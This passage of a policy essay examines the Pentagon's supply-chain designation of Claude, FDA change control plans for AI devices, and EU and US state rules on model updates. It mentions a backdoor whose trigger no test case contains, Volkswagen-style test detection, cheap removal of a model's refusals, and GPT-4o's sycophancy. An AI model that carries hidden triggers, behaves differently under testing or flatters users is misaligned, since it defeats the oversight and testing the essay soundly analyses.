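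Congress could settle the argument over the definition by adding "maliciously" before "manipulate" in section 4713, or by restoring "subvert". With either change, the section would no longer cover an open refusal, though agencies could still decline to buy from a vendor whose terms they disliked. A more ambitious amendment could create a separate ground for excluding a supplier that might withhold an essential service. That would address the government's operational concern without calling an honest vendor a supply chain risk, a label meant for saboteurs.

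On October 13, Anthropic took the quicker route and asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling. The majority explicitly said that the two definitions differ, which weakens the claim of a conflict with Lin's ruling, at least on the statute. The Pentagon declined to comment.

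The full court rehears a case (en banc) only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so, which is rare. But Samuel Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they will probably rehear this one. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though a split panel and a broad new reading of a statute make a case a better candidate for rehearing than most.

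The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and no decision had been publicly reported by early December. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court. In the meantime, the designation that Lin set aside has no effect, but the one under section 4713 is still in force, and the Department and its contractors still may not use Claude in the Department's systems.

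## Approving updates in advance: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

In both cases over Claude, the judges had to consider what Anthropic might do to a later version. The Commerce Department makes a similar forecast about foreign suppliers when it decides whether their technology poses an "undue or unacceptable risk". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid much of this guesswork by approving an update to an AI device before the manufacturer makes it. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on what may change and which tests the new version has to pass.

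### The predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new application for every important update. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already approved, which need no new application under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The device must be safe and effective without the change, so a company can't get a dangerous product approved by promising to fix it later.

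The agency described what such a plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether software will install the change automatically, and whether every device will get the same version or some hospitals will get their own.
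- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Assessing changes in combination matters because OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o came from several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately.

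Some of the testing rules in the 2024 text would also help against faults in other AI products. The manufacturer has to keep its test data away from the people developing the model, so that they can't tune the new version to the test. It also has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan lets accuracy fall by up to three percentage points, and each update lowers it by two. Every version would pass the comparison with its predecessor, but the second update would fail the comparison with the original because accuracy would have fallen by four points.

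If a new version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it has to record the failure and abandon the change.

### A worked example: the intensive care monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms and requires sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, to stay within a set margin of the original version's.

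The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version catches 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is three points. The manufacturer has to show that the new version catches more than 87 percent. If it catches 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test, its sensitivity is 89.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 87.6 to 91.4 percent. The whole interval is above 87 percent, so the version passes. If it catches 179 of 200, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval extends down to about 85 percent, so the version fails.

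This reverses the usual burden of proof in testing an update. A customer checking a hosted model for changes has to show that something is wrong, which is hard to do with a small sample, so a small sample favours the vendor. Here the manufacturer has to show that nothing important has got worse, so a small sample works against the manufacturer. The margin still allows some decline, and a version three percentage points worse than the original would miss 30 more emergencies in every 1,000.

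The FDA's examples also show which changes have to come back for a new review:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
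| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in its protocol |
| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

In the monitor's case, retraining unexpectedly gave the model the ability to predict instability. This might be valuable, but the manufacturer can't advertise it under the plan because nobody had agreed on how to test it. The rule is applied even more strictly in the ventilator case, where the FDA had approved the change itself and the manufacturer departed only from the method. A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

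### Labels, rollback and missing results

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has an approved plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It shouldn't describe changes the manufacturer hasn't made yet, since users could mistake them for existing features. A public summary should cover the planned changes and the tests they must pass, although the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

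A hospital with such a label would know far more about an update than Claude Code's users did in the spring of 2026. But most of these rules are recommendations. Congress said the FDA "may require" labels, performance standards and notice to users if a device stops working as intended.

Rollback gets even less attention. It appears in an appendix, where the last in a long list of questions for manufacturers to consider is whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. Another question is whether users will be able to refuse an update. Being able to return to the last good version seems too important to be optional for a device that keeps someone breathing.

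All six examples in the guidance are hypothetical, and it includes no results from real devices. The examples explain how the system should work, but they are not evidence that updates made under a plan have been safer than other updates.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Sysart, a compliance advice website, recommends checking every model update and prompt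 change against this definition.

*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act, a passage explaining the law's purpose, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example that may require a new assessment. It exempts systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed at the start. This is similar to the American plan, but the recital gives much less detail about what the provider has to write down.

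The provider can therefore reduce its later work by describing future changes broadly in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls this a strategic choice. In one of its hypothetical cases, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model in its hiring tool with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends largely on whether it anticipated such a swap. If a regulator accepted "we will upgrade the underlying model from time to time" as a planned change, it would be approving almost any new model in advance.

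CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. Asking whether an updated device needs testing together with the equipment that uses its output, as the FDA suggests, would help to catch this problem.

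### What applies in December 2026

None of these reassessment duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

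Systems already on sale when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to change the designs. A vendor might put off a security improvement that would trigger an expensive assessment.

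The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Vendors must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. These duties do not include getting official approval for each update. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

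The Act also exempts AI supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help a European defence ministry that shared the Pentagon's worries about Claude.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model may take on the duties of a vendor. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A model that its original vendor trains further still counts as the same model.

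Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the US House committees' example, someone removed most of a Zhipu model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, far less than a third of the cost of training a leading model. Editing a system prompt can also change a model's behaviour, and it requires no training.

The JRC, the Commission's research service, has proposed measuring the change in behaviour as part of the decision. One method compares the original and updated models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, and the other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model. Comparing individual answers is better for security because a model can reverse its answers without changing its score, as the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed. However, this comparison can only detect changes in answers to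 the questions included in the test.

California and New York leave more of the decision to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

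Neither state has to approve the new version before its release. Customers would learn from the reports that a major change had happened and what the vendor had tested. The reports would probably not cover bugs in the serving software or new lines in the system prompt, which caused much of the documented trouble with Claude and Grok.

### A product without a list of tasks

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. This suits a monitor with a single function. It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot's tasks range from writing software to explaining contracts and comforting the bereaved, and no list of them would be complete. CERRE similarly says that, under EU law, general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment against which a regulator could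 compare a later version.

If OpenAI had needed an approved plan for its GPT-4o update in April 2025, the plan would probably have listed the tests OpenAI already used, which did not reveal the problem. Under a protocol based on numerical pass marks, OpenAI might also have given its staff's unease about the model even less weight than it did. But a plan would have required the company to tell users about the update, which might have brought complaints sooner.

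Regulators can avoid some of this by approving a particular use instead of the whole model. In another of CERRE's cases, a company builds a tool on top of a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system with a defined purpose, so it has something definite to test. But it can keep its promises about updates only if the vendor of the underlying model tells it when that model changes, and most vendors' contracts don't guarantee this. CERRE also warns that AI agents might drift into high-risk tasks that nobody assigned them.

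### Tampering under an approved plan

These rules mostly depend on the manufacturer being honest. The manufacturer collects the test data, runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files, and the FDA does not review each update made under the plan. A dishonest manufacturer could falsify the results. It could also put a backdoor in the intensive care monitor, and the new version would pass with genuine results if no test case contained the trigger.

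Companies have cheated official tests in this way. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully limited pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect that the cars were being tested.

The FDA considers tampering by people other than the manufacturer, and suggests that companies explain how they will prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model's performance. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems also address attacks by third parties. Neither covers the fear the Pentagon expressed about Anthropic, that the vendor itself would be the attacker.

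Even so, recording and testing changes makes tampering harder to hide. A rogue employee would have to get any change to the monitor through a documented process, and couldn't check it against test data that the developers aren't allowed to see. If the employee skips the process, the missing record is evidence. Version numbers let investigators match a cluster of missed emergencies to a particular update. A regulator can also act on a departure from the plan without proving that anyone meant harm. Under section 3252, by contrast, the Pentagon had to argue about Anthropic's motives.

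This protects well against a rogue employee and many honest mistakes. It protects less well against a company whose managers agree to the sabotage, because they control the records. Still, each additional person who must falsify something is another potential witness. Records usually help after the harm has happened, when someone has a reason to look at them.

A customer can use the same method without waiting for a regulator. The Pentagon could have agreed with Anthropic that each new version of Claude must refuse fewer than 1 percent of a defined set of lawful military requests. If a version refused none of about 300 varied prompts from that set, the Pentagon could be 95 percent confident that it met the limit. This test would address the risk of an open refusal, on which the D.C. Circuit relied, and would cost far less than removing Claude from every contractor's systems. But Anthropic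 would have to accept the list of requests, and it would not accept those involving autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.
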